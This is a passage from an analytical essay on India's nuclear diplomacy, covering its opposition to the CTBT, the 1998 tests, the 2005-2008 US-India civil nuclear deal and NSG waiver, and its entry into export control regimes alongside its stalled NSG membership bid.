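Under Article XIV, the CTBT takes effect only after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2, including India, have ratified it. Britain, Russia and China insisted on such a rule, with support from Pakistan and Egypt. They argued that a test ban would not last if a state able to test stayed outside it. The United States and most of the European Union preferred a more flexible rule, but by the summer of 1996 Washington did not want to reopen the text.

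A draft of the test ban treaty dated 28 May required ratification by 37 states that hosted certain monitoring facilities, including India, before the treaty could take effect. On 26 June, six days after announcing its refusal, India tried to get off this list by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring network, which would have let the treaty go ahead without it. Two days later the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, issued a new draft with a list based on nuclear reactors that still included India.

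India then opposed the treaty much more strongly. It could no longer stand aside, as it had with the NPT in 1968, because the treaty could not take effect for anyone without it. Every government that wanted the ban would now have a reason to press India to ratify. Under Article XIV, if the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified it could also meet and agree on measures to speed up ratification. India thought these might include sanctions.

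In August Ghose told the conference that it was unprecedented to deny a sovereign country its right of voluntary consent to a treaty. This legal argument was weak. Ramaker formally stated that Article XIV obliged no state to sign and did not refer to Security Council sanctions. American Secretary of State Warren Christopher also gave a written assurance that Washington did not read the clause as allowing sanctions. Indian Foreign Minister Inder Gujral answered that a bilateral promise could not settle a problem in a multilateral treaty. He added that negotiators had changed the supposedly final text to meet Chinese concerns about inspections but would not change it for India. India had proposed using the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for entry into force, which required ratification by any 65 states.

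India's account of these events was selective. Its diplomats complained that the clause appeared after they had announced their refusal, but the May draft had already made India's ratification necessary, and Ghose objected to the idea on 20 June. In 1994, India itself had wanted the key countries included from the outset. But Mexico disliked the clause too. On the day of Ghose's announcement, its delegate, Antonio de Icaza, warned that requiring named states to ratify could seem discriminatory and that a single state could hold up the treaty for unrelated reasons.

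### The blocked consensus and the vote

The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so India could block the text on its own. Ghose blocked it in August, saying India would not agree to the conference forwarding it to the General Assembly in any form (United Nations, *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told*, 1996). The next month, India's representative in New York, Prakash Shah, said India would have let the treaty go forward if the drafters had left out the entry-into-force clause. His claim is plausible, given how India had behaved in 1968.

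Other governments suspected a simpler motive. The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, said that India opposed the test ban just to keep its nuclear option, according to RFE/RL (1996). Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, accused India of hypocrisy because it had rejected regional restraints, saying it could accept only global ones that bound the nuclear powers, and was now rejecting a global one.

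Australia bypassed the veto by taking the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India. India declared that it would never sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, not later". The next day, Ghose and Shah told reporters that India would keep pressing for the phased elimination of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996).

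### The 1998 tests and the moratorium

Ledogar's suspicion had some basis. In December 1995 the *New York Times* had reported that India was preparing a nuclear test. The Indian government denied it, but Mistry notes activity around the 1974 test site and thinks the threat of sanctions helped deter a test.

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that had long promised to arm India with nuclear weapons, took office in March 1998. On 11 and 13 May, India tested what it said were five devices and declared itself a nuclear weapons state. Pakistan tested later that month.

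On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned both countries' tests and demanded that they conduct no more. It also called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, and producing material for bombs. It urged them to join the NPT and the CTBT without conditions, while recalling that neither could be a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The resolution imposed no sanctions, but the United States cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit, and Japan suspended new loans. The United States waived its remaining test-related sanctions in September 2001, although India had joined neither treaty.

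India has complied with the demand to stop testing and little else. It has not tested a nuclear weapon since 13 May 1998, but it has kept building them. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimated India's stockpile at 190 warheads in January 2026, up from 180 a year earlier (reported in Mint, *SIPRI’s latest nuclear update should nudge India to spell out its position*, 2026).

For a time India seemed ready to accept the legal duty. Immediately after the tests, it said it would consider adhering to some of the CTBT's undertakings. In September 1998 Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the UN that India was prepared to conclude its talks on joining, so that the treaty's entry into force would not be delayed beyond September 1999. The treaty still permitted subcritical tests, set no timetable for disarmament and listed India in Annex 2, as it had when India vowed never to sign.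 But India now had its own test data and wanted sanctions lifted, so the offer may have been partly a bargaining move. India never signed, and the pressure to do so eased after the United States Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999.

India has kept a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. On 19 October 2026 (News India Times, 2026), Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, reaffirmed it at the UN. He also said India was prepared to turn two other promises into multilateral legal arrangements: not to use nuclear weapons first, and not to use them against states that have none. The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable* reports no such offer on testing, only the moratorium.

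India's moratorium covers the same explosions that the treaty would forbid, but India can resume testing whenever it likes, and it values that freedom. A party to the CTBT would have to give six months' notice of withdrawal and explain what extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Once the treaty was in force, that party might also have to admit inspectors to a suspected test site. When President Trump spoke in late 2025 of resuming American tests, Hindustan Times' *Trump's nuclear talk* argued that India would need to rethink its moratorium if China and Pakistan began testing.

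The United States and China have signed the CTBT but, like India, have not ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). All three say their policy is not to test, though the United States and Russia have threatened to resume testing. As signatories, the United States and China are still expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose, an expectation India has avoided by not signing.

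### Equal rules or weapons of little value?

The two treaties differed in several ways at once.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | CTBT |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Making, holding and using the weapons | Nuclear explosions |
| Existing arsenals | Owners must destroy them | Owners keep them |
| Entry into force | After any 65 ratifications | After ratification by 44 named states |
| What India gave up, or would have given up | 1,044 tonnes of mustard, almost all of it in bulk storage | The ability to test nuclear weapons |
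| Cost of staying outside | Restrictions on trade in listed chemicals | No trade restrictions in the treaty |

India says it joined the chemical weapons convention because it treats all parties equally, and rejected the test ban because it does not. Their results do differ in this way, since the convention leaves no party with chemical weapons while the test ban leaves the nuclear powers with tested arsenals. The explanation also fits what India told the Conference on Disarmament in 1996. It is hard to imagine India destroying its mustard gas under a treaty that let the United States and Russia keep theirs.

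But India supported a test ban for four decades, even though a ban alone would have let the nuclear powers keep their weapons. In 1994 it was ready to negotiate without a promise of disarmament. In 1998, after testing, it offered to join the treaty it had called unequal. If inequality had been decisive, India should have objected in all three cases. Its need to test fits its changes in position better, at least from 1995, when it was apparently preparing a test.

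India has also joined an unequal treaty when less was at stake. Mistry cites the Antarctic Treaty, which gives a say in decisions only to states active on the continent and so disadvantages poorer countries. India sent a scientific expedition and joined. Unlike the NPT's cut-off date, this was a barrier India could overcome by its own efforts.

Mistry's explanation relies heavily on domestic politics. He argues that Indian governments with secure majorities could accept nuclear restraint, as in 1963 and 1994, while weak ones could not risk looking soft, as in 1968 and 1996. Polls in 1995 and 1996 found that 50 to 60 per cent of urban Indians supported a nuclear test. Hostile press coverage made the CTBT unpopular, especially once the debate turned to sovereignty. But domestic weakness is not a full explanation, because the same weak coalition ratified the chemical convention in 1996 and admitted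 to the secret stockpile in 1997 without a political fight. Weakness mattered only on an issue that voters cared about, and many Indians saw the nuclear programme, unlike chemical weapons, as a symbol of independence and technical achievement as well as a means of defence.

Trade complicates the comparison too, because India's chemical companies stood to lose business if the country stayed outside the convention. But India had put up with more than twenty years of restrictions on nuclear trade rather than sign the NPT, so commercial pressure had not been enough to make it give up the option of building nuclear weapons.

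The low military and political value of chemical weapons probably explains more of the contrast than the convention's equal rules do, though India may well not have joined without them. The closest nuclear counterpart to the convention is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been open to all states since 2017 and requires every party to give up nuclear weapons. India has declined to join, and Tewari told the UN in October 2026 that the treaty creates no obligations for India, according to The Tribune. Equal rules were therefore not enough to persuade India. But the refusal does not show that India would keep its weapons if others gave theirs up, because no nuclear-armed state has joined, and India would have had to disarm while China and Pakistan did not.

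A 1994 poll of the Indian elite gives some idea of how India might have responded if the nuclear powers had also been willing to disarm. A third wanted India to build nuclear weapons openly, while 57 per cent preferred to keep the option without using it. In this second group, 58 per cent, or about a third of everyone polled, would have given up the option if the nuclear powers had agreed to disarm by a set date.

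## How did India regain nuclear trade without signing the NPT?

The United States waived its last test-related sanctions on India in 2001, but India still could not buy reactors or uranium from most of the world. NSG members would supply a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India counted as one because it first tested a nuclear device after the NPT's 1967 cut-off date. It could have met the condition only by giving up its weapons.

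The restriction hurt India because it was short of uranium. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told parliament in August 2007 that domestic supplies were "highly inadequate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances*. The country's 15 power reactors generated less than 3 per cent of its electricity, based on figures the Indian government published in March 2006.

### The joint statement of July 2005

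Manmohan Singh met President George W. Bush in Washington on 18 July 2005. In the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2005), Bush said that India, "as a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", should have the same benefits as other such states. He promised to ask Congress to change American law and to work with allies to adjust international rules.

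In return, Manmohan Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, declare the civilian ones to the IAEA and place them under safeguards. India would also sign an Additional Protocol, which normally gives inspectors more information and wider access than basic safeguards do. It would work with the United States towards a treaty ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. His other promises mostly continued existing policy. India would not test nuclear weapons, would not pass enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, and would follow the guidelines of the MTCR and the NSG.

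The NPT has no category for a "state with advanced nuclear technology". The phrase let India claim the same standing as the United States without the United States having to call it a nuclear-weapon state. According to the Arms Control Association, Nicholas Burns, a senior American diplomat, told reporters the next day that the United States was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state. Manmohan Singh assured parliament that nothing in the statement limited India's weapons programme.

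### Which reactors India opened to inspectors

In March 2006, India published its separation plan, *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006). It offered to place 14 of India's 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under safeguards by 2014. The final version, *India’s final Nuclear Separation Plan* (Government of India, 2007), lists the 14, and *N-separation plan tabled in Parliament* (Rediff, 2006) lists the eight left out.

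| Group | Reactors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Already covered by older safeguards agreements | Tarapur 1 and 2, Rajasthan 1 and 2, Kudankulam 1 and 2 | 6 |
| Newly offered, in stages from 2007 to 2014 | Rajasthan 3 to 6, Kakrapar 1 and 2, Narora 1 and 2 | 8 |
| Left outside | Tarapur 3 and 4, Kaiga 1 to 4, Kalpakkam 1 and 2 | 8 |

The Indian government said the share of its reactor capacity under safeguards would rise from 19 to 65 per cent. This overstates the plan's effect, because older agreements already covered six of the 14 reactors to be safeguarded, including the two at Kudankulam, which were still under construction. The eight newly offered reactors had a combined capacity of 1,760 megawatts, while the eight left outside safeguards had about 2,400.

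India itself chose which facilities to list as civilian, a choice the plan describes as "solely an Indian determination". It kept a facility off the list if inspection might harm national security or if it stood within a larger military site. India also kept the sole right to decide which future reactors would be civilian. Manmohan Singh told the Parliament of India (2006) that India "will not be constrained in any way" in building new facilities, civilian or military.

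The plan excluded India's two fast breeder reactors. A breeder can make more plutonium than it consumes, so it could help a weapons programme as well as a country short of uranium. India did agree to close CIRUS, the research reactor that had supplied the plutonium for the 1974 test, but it did not have to do so until 2010.

Frontline's *Hurdles ahead* judged that the plan addressed all the concerns of India's atomic energy department but fell well short of American expectations. Days before Bush arrived in New Delhi to conclude the talks, Manmohan Singh told legislators that India would offer 65 per cent of its capacity, and the United States accepted that figure, as the Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* notes.

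### What American law demanded

American law normally allowed nuclear exports to a state like India only if all its nuclear facilities were under safeguards. Congress created an exception in December 2006 with the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* (the Hyde Act). Before using the exception, the president had to determine that India had, among other things, provided a credible separation plan, completed all the legal steps needed before signing a permanent safeguards agreement, and made "substantial progress" towards an Additional Protocol. The NSG also had to approve supply to India by consensus, which gave every NSG government a veto over American nuclear trade with India.

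Section 106 of the act ends the exception if the president determines that India has tested a nuclear device. Other sections require the United States to stop exports if an Indian company or official makes a significant transfer of nuclear or missile goods that violates NSG or MTCR guidelines, unless the president waives the requirement. Congress also asked for annual reports on India's production of weapons material and on its help in containing Iran's nuclear programme. The act placed legal duties only on the American government, but it set consequences for certain Indian actions.

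The two governments then negotiated a "123 Agreement", named after the section of the American Atomic Energy Act that governs nuclear cooperation with other countries. They released the text in August 2007 in the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007). Article 2(4) leaves each side free to use nuclear material and technology it develops independently, including in military facilities. The United States also agreed to let India reprocess fuel supplied under the agreement (separate plutonium from it after use), provided that India built a new plant to do so and put it under safeguards.

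India had worried that suppliers might sell it reactors and later cut off the fuel. The United States therefore promised to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to cover any disruption over the lifetime of the reactors. If fuel deliveries stopped anyway, the two governments would call together other suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them.

### What would follow another nuclear test?

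The 123 Agreement does not mention nuclear tests, but either side may end it for any reason with a year's notice. Indian and American officials described the consequences of a test differently. *Minding the Gaps* (2008), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compares their statements. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh told parliament that the agreement did not affect India's right to test, and his foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said it would not constrain a future government. American officials told Congress that after a test the United States could stop all cooperation at once and ask for its fuel and equipment back. They added that the promises to supply fuel covered only disruptions that were not India's fault.

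These statements are legally compatible, because India kept the right to test and the United States kept the right to stop trading. The two governments disagreed about the consequences of a test. Indian ministers told parliament that the fuel reserve would protect the country's reactors if cooperation ended, while American officials said the fuel promises would not protect India from the consequences of a test.

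Some Indian critics thought the government had conceded too much. A commentary published with the agreement, *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released* (2007), warned that dependence on American supplies would help bind India to the conditions in the Hyde Act. The Left parties, whose votes kept the government in office, withdrew their support over the agreement in July 2008. The government survived a confidence vote that month and went ahead. This fits poorly with Mistry's argument that accepting nuclear restraint is too politically risky for weak Indian governments, unless voters saw the agreement as a gain in status and energy rather than a restraint.

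### The safeguards agreement

The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008. The text, in the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), works as follows:

1. India decides which facilities to offer and notifies the IAEA in writing. Each facility joins an annex to the agreement on the day the notice arrives. When India signed the agreement in February 2009, the annex was blank.
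2. India promises not to use anything covered by the agreement for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose. The IAEA may inspect these items and check India's records against what it finds.
3. Safeguards also follow the material. Plutonium from a listed reactor stays under safeguards after it leaves the reactor, and if India moves safeguarded fuel into an unlisted plant, the plant comes under safeguards for as long as it handles that fuel.
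4. India cannot remove a facility by itself. Safeguards on it end only when India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work.

The agreement forbids the IAEA from interfering with how India uses material and technology that it has developed independently. A non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT must accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, so IAEA inspectors can check whether the state's declaration is complete. In India, they can check only that nothing is diverted from the part of the programme that India has declared.

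India accepted stricter terms than the five nuclear-weapon states. Like India, those states choose which civilian facilities to offer the IAEA, but only they can withdraw them later. Manmohan Singh had spoken in 2005 of India taking on the same responsibilities as the United States, but India ended up with an intermediate status that the NPT does not provide for.

The preamble to India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA states that India may take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop. Neither this agreement nor the 123 Agreement defines the phrase. The Carnegie Endowment thought it probably meant putting unsafeguarded Indian fuel into the reactors and ending inspections there. The operative clauses weigh against this reading because they give India no right to withdraw on its own, but no fuel crisis has yet tested the question.

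India also arranged the order of events to protect itself. It did not have to declare its civilian facilities until it decided that all the right conditions were in place, which in practice meant after suppliers had opened their markets. domain-b's *India operationalises safeguards agreement with the IAEA* (2009) reported that India filed the declaration in October 2009. This was more than a year after the NSG's decision.

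India signed an Additional Protocol in May 2009 and brought it into force in 2014. It is much narrower than the standard version because it deals mainly with reporting exports and does not give inspectors access to undeclared sites.

### How the NSG reached consensus

The United States brought a draft exemption for India to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in Vienna on 21 August 2008. The meeting ended the next day without approving it (RIA Novosti, *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India*, 2008). New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, called the talks "robust and constructive" and expected a revised text (Scoop, *US-India civil nuclear agreement*, 2008).

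Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance to the exemption. They wanted it to end trade automatically if India tested a nuclear weapon, ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India, and require regular reviews. The first demand also had support in the US Congress, where Howard Berman and Ileana Ros-Lehtinen had introduced a resolution in October 2007 urging the administration to seek an exemption with such a clause, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007).

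The governments met again on 4 September. The next day, the *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) repeated India's promises on export controls, the Additional Protocol and sensitive technology, and reaffirmed that India would not use nuclear weapons first. Mukherjee said India remained committed to a "voluntary, unilateral moratorium" on testing, and both adjectives preserved its right to resume testing. The NSG adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September.

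The final text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), shows how little the six obtained:

- **Testing.** There is no automatic cut-off. If any government thinks circumstances require it, the members will meet and act under paragraph 16 of the NSG's guidelines, which treats a nuclear explosion as a reason to consult and an end to supply as one possible response. Any joint response would need consensus, so one supplier could block it.
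- **Enrichment and reprocessing.** There is no ban, but sales remain subject to the guidelines' existing call for restraint.
- **Review.** Governments tell each other at every plenary about the sales they have approved, but the exemption has no expiry date.

The NSG based the exemption on India's "commitments and actions", which India had restated on 5 September, and added that it did so "without prejudice to national positions". New Zealand, for example, could then hold that a test would end the exemption, while India could maintain that it had promised nothing new. The wording probably made agreement possible, but it postponed the dispute about testing.

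It is hard to tell how much the wording mattered compared with American pressure. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the exemption, condemned "strong-arm pressure" on six governments in its statement on the decision. The *NSG Public Statement* (2008) reports only that governments exchanged views and addressed questions about the draft. But no government that objected was willing to block a decision that the United States strongly wanted.

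### What India gave and what it received

The US Congress approved the 123 Agreement in October 2008, and it took effect in December. The table pairs each Indian commitment with the most closely related benefit, although the two sides did not exchange them one for one.

| What India undertook | What India received |
|---|---|
| To separate civilian from military facilities and put 14 of 22 power reactors under safeguards | Access to foreign reactors, fuel and technology for safeguarded facilities, with no inspection of the rest |
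| To keep safeguards on civilian facilities permanently | American promises on fuel supply, and a mention of "corrective measures" |
| To build a safeguarded reprocessing plant | American consent to reprocess fuel supplied under the 123 Agreement |
| To follow NSG guidelines and withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states without it | Consultation about changes to the guidelines, but no vote |
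| To continue its voluntary moratorium on testing and work towards a treaty on weapons material | No clause in the waiver or the 123 Agreement that would automatically end trade after a test |

India's binding duties concern its civilian nuclear program. Under international law, it must follow its safeguards agreement, the Additional Protocol and the 123 Agreement's rules on American supplies. India also passed a law in 2005 that controls sensitive exports. Its promises about testing, a future treaty on weapons material and the spread of enrichment technology are political, not legally binding. The NSG waiver is also political, and it permits sales to India without requiring them.

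India made no legally binding commitment to stop testing or to stop making material for weapons. It offered a testing moratorium that it could end, and support for a treaty that had not yet been negotiated. But the agreements gave India more to lose from a test, because foreign suppliers might respond by cutting off the fuel and reactors they now sold it. India had refused a legal ban on testing in 1996, but it accepted the risk of this penalty.

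By 2008 India had dropped Trivedi's demand for the same controls on every country. It accepted inspections that the nuclear-weapon states could refuse, because it could choose which facilities to list for inspection, keep its weapons programme off that list and buy what it needed abroad. Suppliers still made access to nuclear trade conditional, but they had changed the condition for India alone. Pakistan and Israel, also outside the NPT, received no exemption.

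### Did the exemption weaken the NPT?

The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". The basic complaint was that it was unfair to the treaty's members. Brazil and South Africa, for example, had accepted full safeguards and renounced nuclear weapons, partly in return for access to civil technology. India now had that access without giving up its weapons, so other governments might conclude that a state could refuse these terms and eventually get access anyway.

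Critics also argued that imported fuel would help India make bombs. Previously, any Indian uranium used for weapons was unavailable for generating electricity. If India could run its power stations on imported uranium, it could save its own for weapons without losing electricity. Asked about this in July 2007, Burns replied that "what India does on the strategic side is India's business".

Defenders such as Mukherjee said the agreement would strengthen the nonproliferation system. SPAN's *Benefits of U.S.-India Civilian Nuclear Cooperation* (2022), a retrospective from an American magazine published in India, stresses that the agreement brought the civilian programme under international safeguards. India had refused the NPT for almost forty years, so insisting on full safeguards would probably have left inspectors with the six reactors they already had. The agreement improved on that by adding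 eight more.

This defence is flawed because it relies on the number of reactors under inspection. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported experts' view that the type of facility also mattered, since some pose a much greater risk than others. India allowed inspections of reactors that mostly made electricity, but not of its breeder reactors and other plants suited to producing weapons material. Inspections prevent India from using plutonium from the eight added reactors in bombs, but it still has enough capacity to keep building them.

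India has generally kept its inspection commitments. It began adding facilities to the annex in 2009 and was still doing so in January 2020, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2020). It has also kept its moratorium on testing. Its arsenal has kept growing, which is consistent with the critics' warning about fuel but does not prove it, since India could have expanded the arsenal with its own uranium anyway. There is also no clear link between the exemption and the NPT's later troubles. The 2015 review conference broke down over a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference broke down over the war in Ukraine.

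The trade that followed was smaller than the agreement's promoters had hoped, especially for American companies. India soon signed cooperation agreements with many suppliers, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, written after 2010, found that American companies had not yet begun nuclear trade with India. They were worried about an Indian law of August 2010 that exposed suppliers to claims after a nuclear accident. That law probably did more than any nonproliferation rule to keep American reactors out after 2008. India has since bought uranium from several countries, and Russia has been building more reactors at Kudankulam, but plans for large American and French power stations were negotiated for years without construction starting.

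## Why did three export control regimes admit India while the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not?

The 2008 waiver let India buy reactors and uranium, but it gave India no vote on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. From 2010 India sought membership of all four export control regimes, although for much of the Cold War it had regarded such groups as cartels aimed at countries like itself.

### From target to follower of the rules

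Sood (2018) writes in *India and Non-Proliferation Export Control Regimes* that India saw the groups as "technology denial regimes" in the 1970s and 1980s. It thought rich countries were using the danger of weapons as a pretext to keep civilian technology from poor ones, and it called this neo-colonialism. Sood set up the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry and later served as the prime minister's special envoy, so he writes as an insider with a record to defend.

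The history of India's space programme partly supports the complaint. Indian engineers had worked closely with American, Soviet and French colleagues through the 1970s. In 1983 India announced a missile programme, and the G7 countries began the talks that produced the MTCR. The new rules treated a civilian satellite launcher like a missile, so foreign help for Indian space projects shrank, even though a separate agency under the defence ministry ran the missile programme. In the early 1990s the United States imposed sanctions on Indian and Russian organisations over the sale of Russian rocket engines for an Indian satellite launcher, although neither India nor Russia belonged to the MTCR at the time.

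India also objected to how suppliers made these rules. At the UN it argued that all states should negotiate controls together in treaties, instead of leaving them to small groups of like-minded countries. For example, fifteen Western countries set up the Australia Group in 1985 while diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating a chemical weapons treaty with its own trade controls.

India changed its mind about export controls for several reasons. Dual-use chemicals from Indian manufacturers turned up in Iran and Iraq, where the use of chemical weapons was well documented. China was helping Pakistan with nuclear weapons and missiles, which made the spread of such technology a direct threat to India. And from the early 1990s, India was opening its economy and wanted more foreign technology.

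India began by controlling its own exports. In 1993 it put controls on the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in 1995 it added lists of nuclear items and other sensitive equipment. In 2000 it combined these into one list with eight categories, called SCOMET (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). According to Sood, the new categories made it easier to match India's list to the regimes' lists.

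No control list can cover everything that might help a weapons programme, so India's Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Act of 2005 added "catch-all" controls, which can apply to an unlisted item if it may be headed for such a programme. The Act also covered middlemen, goods passing through Indian ports, and "intangible" transfers such as a design sent by email. In 2004, the UN Security Council had required all states to adopt controls of this kind, after the exposure of a Pakistani network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

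American rewards encouraged India to tighten its export controls. As it did so and accepted inspections of how it used American goods, the United States lifted sanctions on some Indian organisations and refused fewer licences. But India had introduced its first controls on chemicals about ten years earlier, so these rewards are only part of the explanation.

India agreed to follow the regimes' rules long before it joined any of them, starting with those of the MTCR and the NSG in July 2005. In 2010 President Barack Obama said that the United States would support India's membership of all four regimes, in phases, as India adopted their requirements. He also promised to "encourage the evolution of regime membership criteria", which suggests that American officials already expected the NSG's criteria to be a problem.

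### The MTCR, Wassenaar and the Australia Group

India applied to the MTCR in June 2015. At the plenary that October almost every member supported it, but Italy objected. Two Italian marines had shot dead two Indian fishermen off Kerala in 2012, and Italy was unhappy about the long legal proceedings against the marines. Italy later withdrew its objection. Both governments denied making a secret deal, but Bauer and Maletta, in *The export control regimes*, judge that Italy's support seemed to depend on progress in the marines' case. On 27 June 2016 India became the first new member since 2004. It entered through a silent procedure, in which a decision passes unless a member objects by a deadline.

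The MTCR considers whether a candidate can make or export missile technology, supports nonproliferation and has a working export control system. It does not limit the missiles that members build for themselves, so India could join without giving up anything in its arsenal.

The Wassenaar Arrangement expects candidates to have similar export controls and to follow the other regimes and the main weapons treaties, including the NPT, "where applicable". That qualifier probably helped India, because members could admit it without settling whether it should have joined the NPT. India had already been adjusting SCOMET to match Wassenaar's lists, which cover encryption software as well as arms. France and Japan acted as co-rapporteurs on India's application, according to the Embassy of India, Tokyo's *India Joins the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), and the plenary admitted India in December 2017.

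The Australia Group's criteria are mandatory, but India already met the hardest ones. It had joined the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons and destroyed its mustard gas. In a press release, the group reported "very strong support" for India at its June 2017 plenary. Members reached consensus after the meeting, and India joined in January 2018. Germany welcomed India's readiness to apply the group's "stringent guidelines and control lists" and said it backed India's entry to all four regimes (*Federal Foreign Office on India joining the Australia Group*, 2018).

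Membership brought India some trade benefits, though none of the regimes obliges members to sell to one another. The benefits are indirect, because an official deciding on an export licence may consider a member less likely to misuse the goods. Bauer and Maletta expected MTCR membership to help India buy American surveillance drones and Israeli Arrow II missiles, and develop its joint production of BrahMos cruise missiles with Russia. WorldECR's *Wassenaar Arrangement admits India as a member* (2017) reported that Indian officials expected membership to bring "high technology tie-ups" with Indian industry.

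India's clearest gain from membership came in 2018, when the US Commerce Department moved it into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many controlled American goods without an individual licence. The rule, reproduced in Visual Compliance's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners*, cites both India's membership of three of the four regimes and its status as a "Major Defense Partner", so India owed the change partly to its closer military ties with the United States.

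India also gained a vote on future rules and new members. China has applied to join the MTCR, and India can now block its application. Bauer and Maletta list this leverage among India's likely reasons for joining, along with prestige and the hope that MTCR membership would help it get into the NSG.

### The application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 2001 the NSG adopted five factors for its members to consider when a government asks to join:

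- whether it can supply items on the control lists, or goods in transit pass through its territory;
- whether it follows the NSG's guidelines;
- whether it enforces them through its own laws;
- whether it supports international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction;
- whether it belongs to and complies with the NPT, a treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone, or an equivalent agreement.

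India had a good case on the first four factors but could not meet the fifth without giving up its weapons. In a paper circulated in 2011, the United States stressed that these were factors to consider, not mandatory criteria, and the text supports this reading. Even so, India's absence from the NPT was a serious obstacle only in the NSG. *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (Hibbs, 2024) notes that the other three regimes do not require compliance with the treaty.

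India applied for membership on 10 May 2016, the day after it adhered to the guidelines. Pakistan applied on 19 May. Its foreign policy adviser, Sartaj Aziz, said that Pakistan had had its application ready for three months and had always planned to submit it after India's. Participants told Hibbs that China had encouraged Pakistan to apply in step with India.

The United States lobbied hard for India. On 3 June Secretary of State John Kerry wrote to several doubtful governments, asking them to "agree not to block consensus on Indian admission". Four days later China's ambassador in Vienna, Shi Zhongjun, wrote to the NSG's chair, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, that NPT membership was "one of the prerequisite factors for consideration of NSG participation" (Kimball 2016, *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*). Shi opposed formally discussing any particular applicant from outside the treaty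 until the group had talked more about such applicants in general.

The word "prerequisite" goes further than the 2001 text and fits poorly with the group's history. France helped found the NSG in 1975 but joined the NPT only in 1992. Japan, another founder, ratified the treaty in 1976, and Argentina entered the group a year before it joined the treaty. The group was flexible with China itself in 2004. One factor is whether a candidate already follows the guidelines, but China promised to do so only once it was a member.

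These precedents help India less than its supporters suggest. France had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and could join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state whenever it chose. Argentina had already accepted full safeguards. All 48 NSG members now belong to the NPT, and none of the earlier cases involved a country that could join the treaty only by disarming.

### What happened in Seoul

The NSG plenary met in Seoul in the last week of June. India sent its top diplomat, Foreign Secretary Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, while Prime Minister Narendra Modi lobbied President Xi Jinping at a summit in Tashkent. The NSG discussed the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the NPT and agreed only to keep talking.

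Accounts differ on how many of the group's 48 governments supported India's application. Some press reports said 38 and others 47. The higher figure matches the Indian foreign ministry's statement that "one country" had raised "procedural hurdles". Bauer and Maletta give a better account, listing seven governments that reportedly opposed the application: Austria, Brazil, China, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey. That leaves at most 41 supporters, which fits the "forty-plus" given in *Joining the Club* by Ayres, who favoured India's admission. Sood also names Mexico as a doubter.

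The NSG does not publish its deliberations, so there is no official count of supporters and opponents. Diplomats told Kimball that some governments that backed India in public joined China in asking for more consultations before any decision.

Some of these governments feared setting a precedent for other states outside the NPT. One representative pointed out that the NSG's guidelines depend on the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which the group might have to reconsider if India joined. Hibbs (2016), in *Club Rules*, reports that most members had considered India's waiver a smaller step than admission, which would let India shape the rules of nuclear trade and might support its claim to equal status with the five permanent members of the Security Council.

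Analysts at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argue that India underestimated the doubts of Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland, which found it easier to speak up once China had taken the lead.

### The demand for equal criteria

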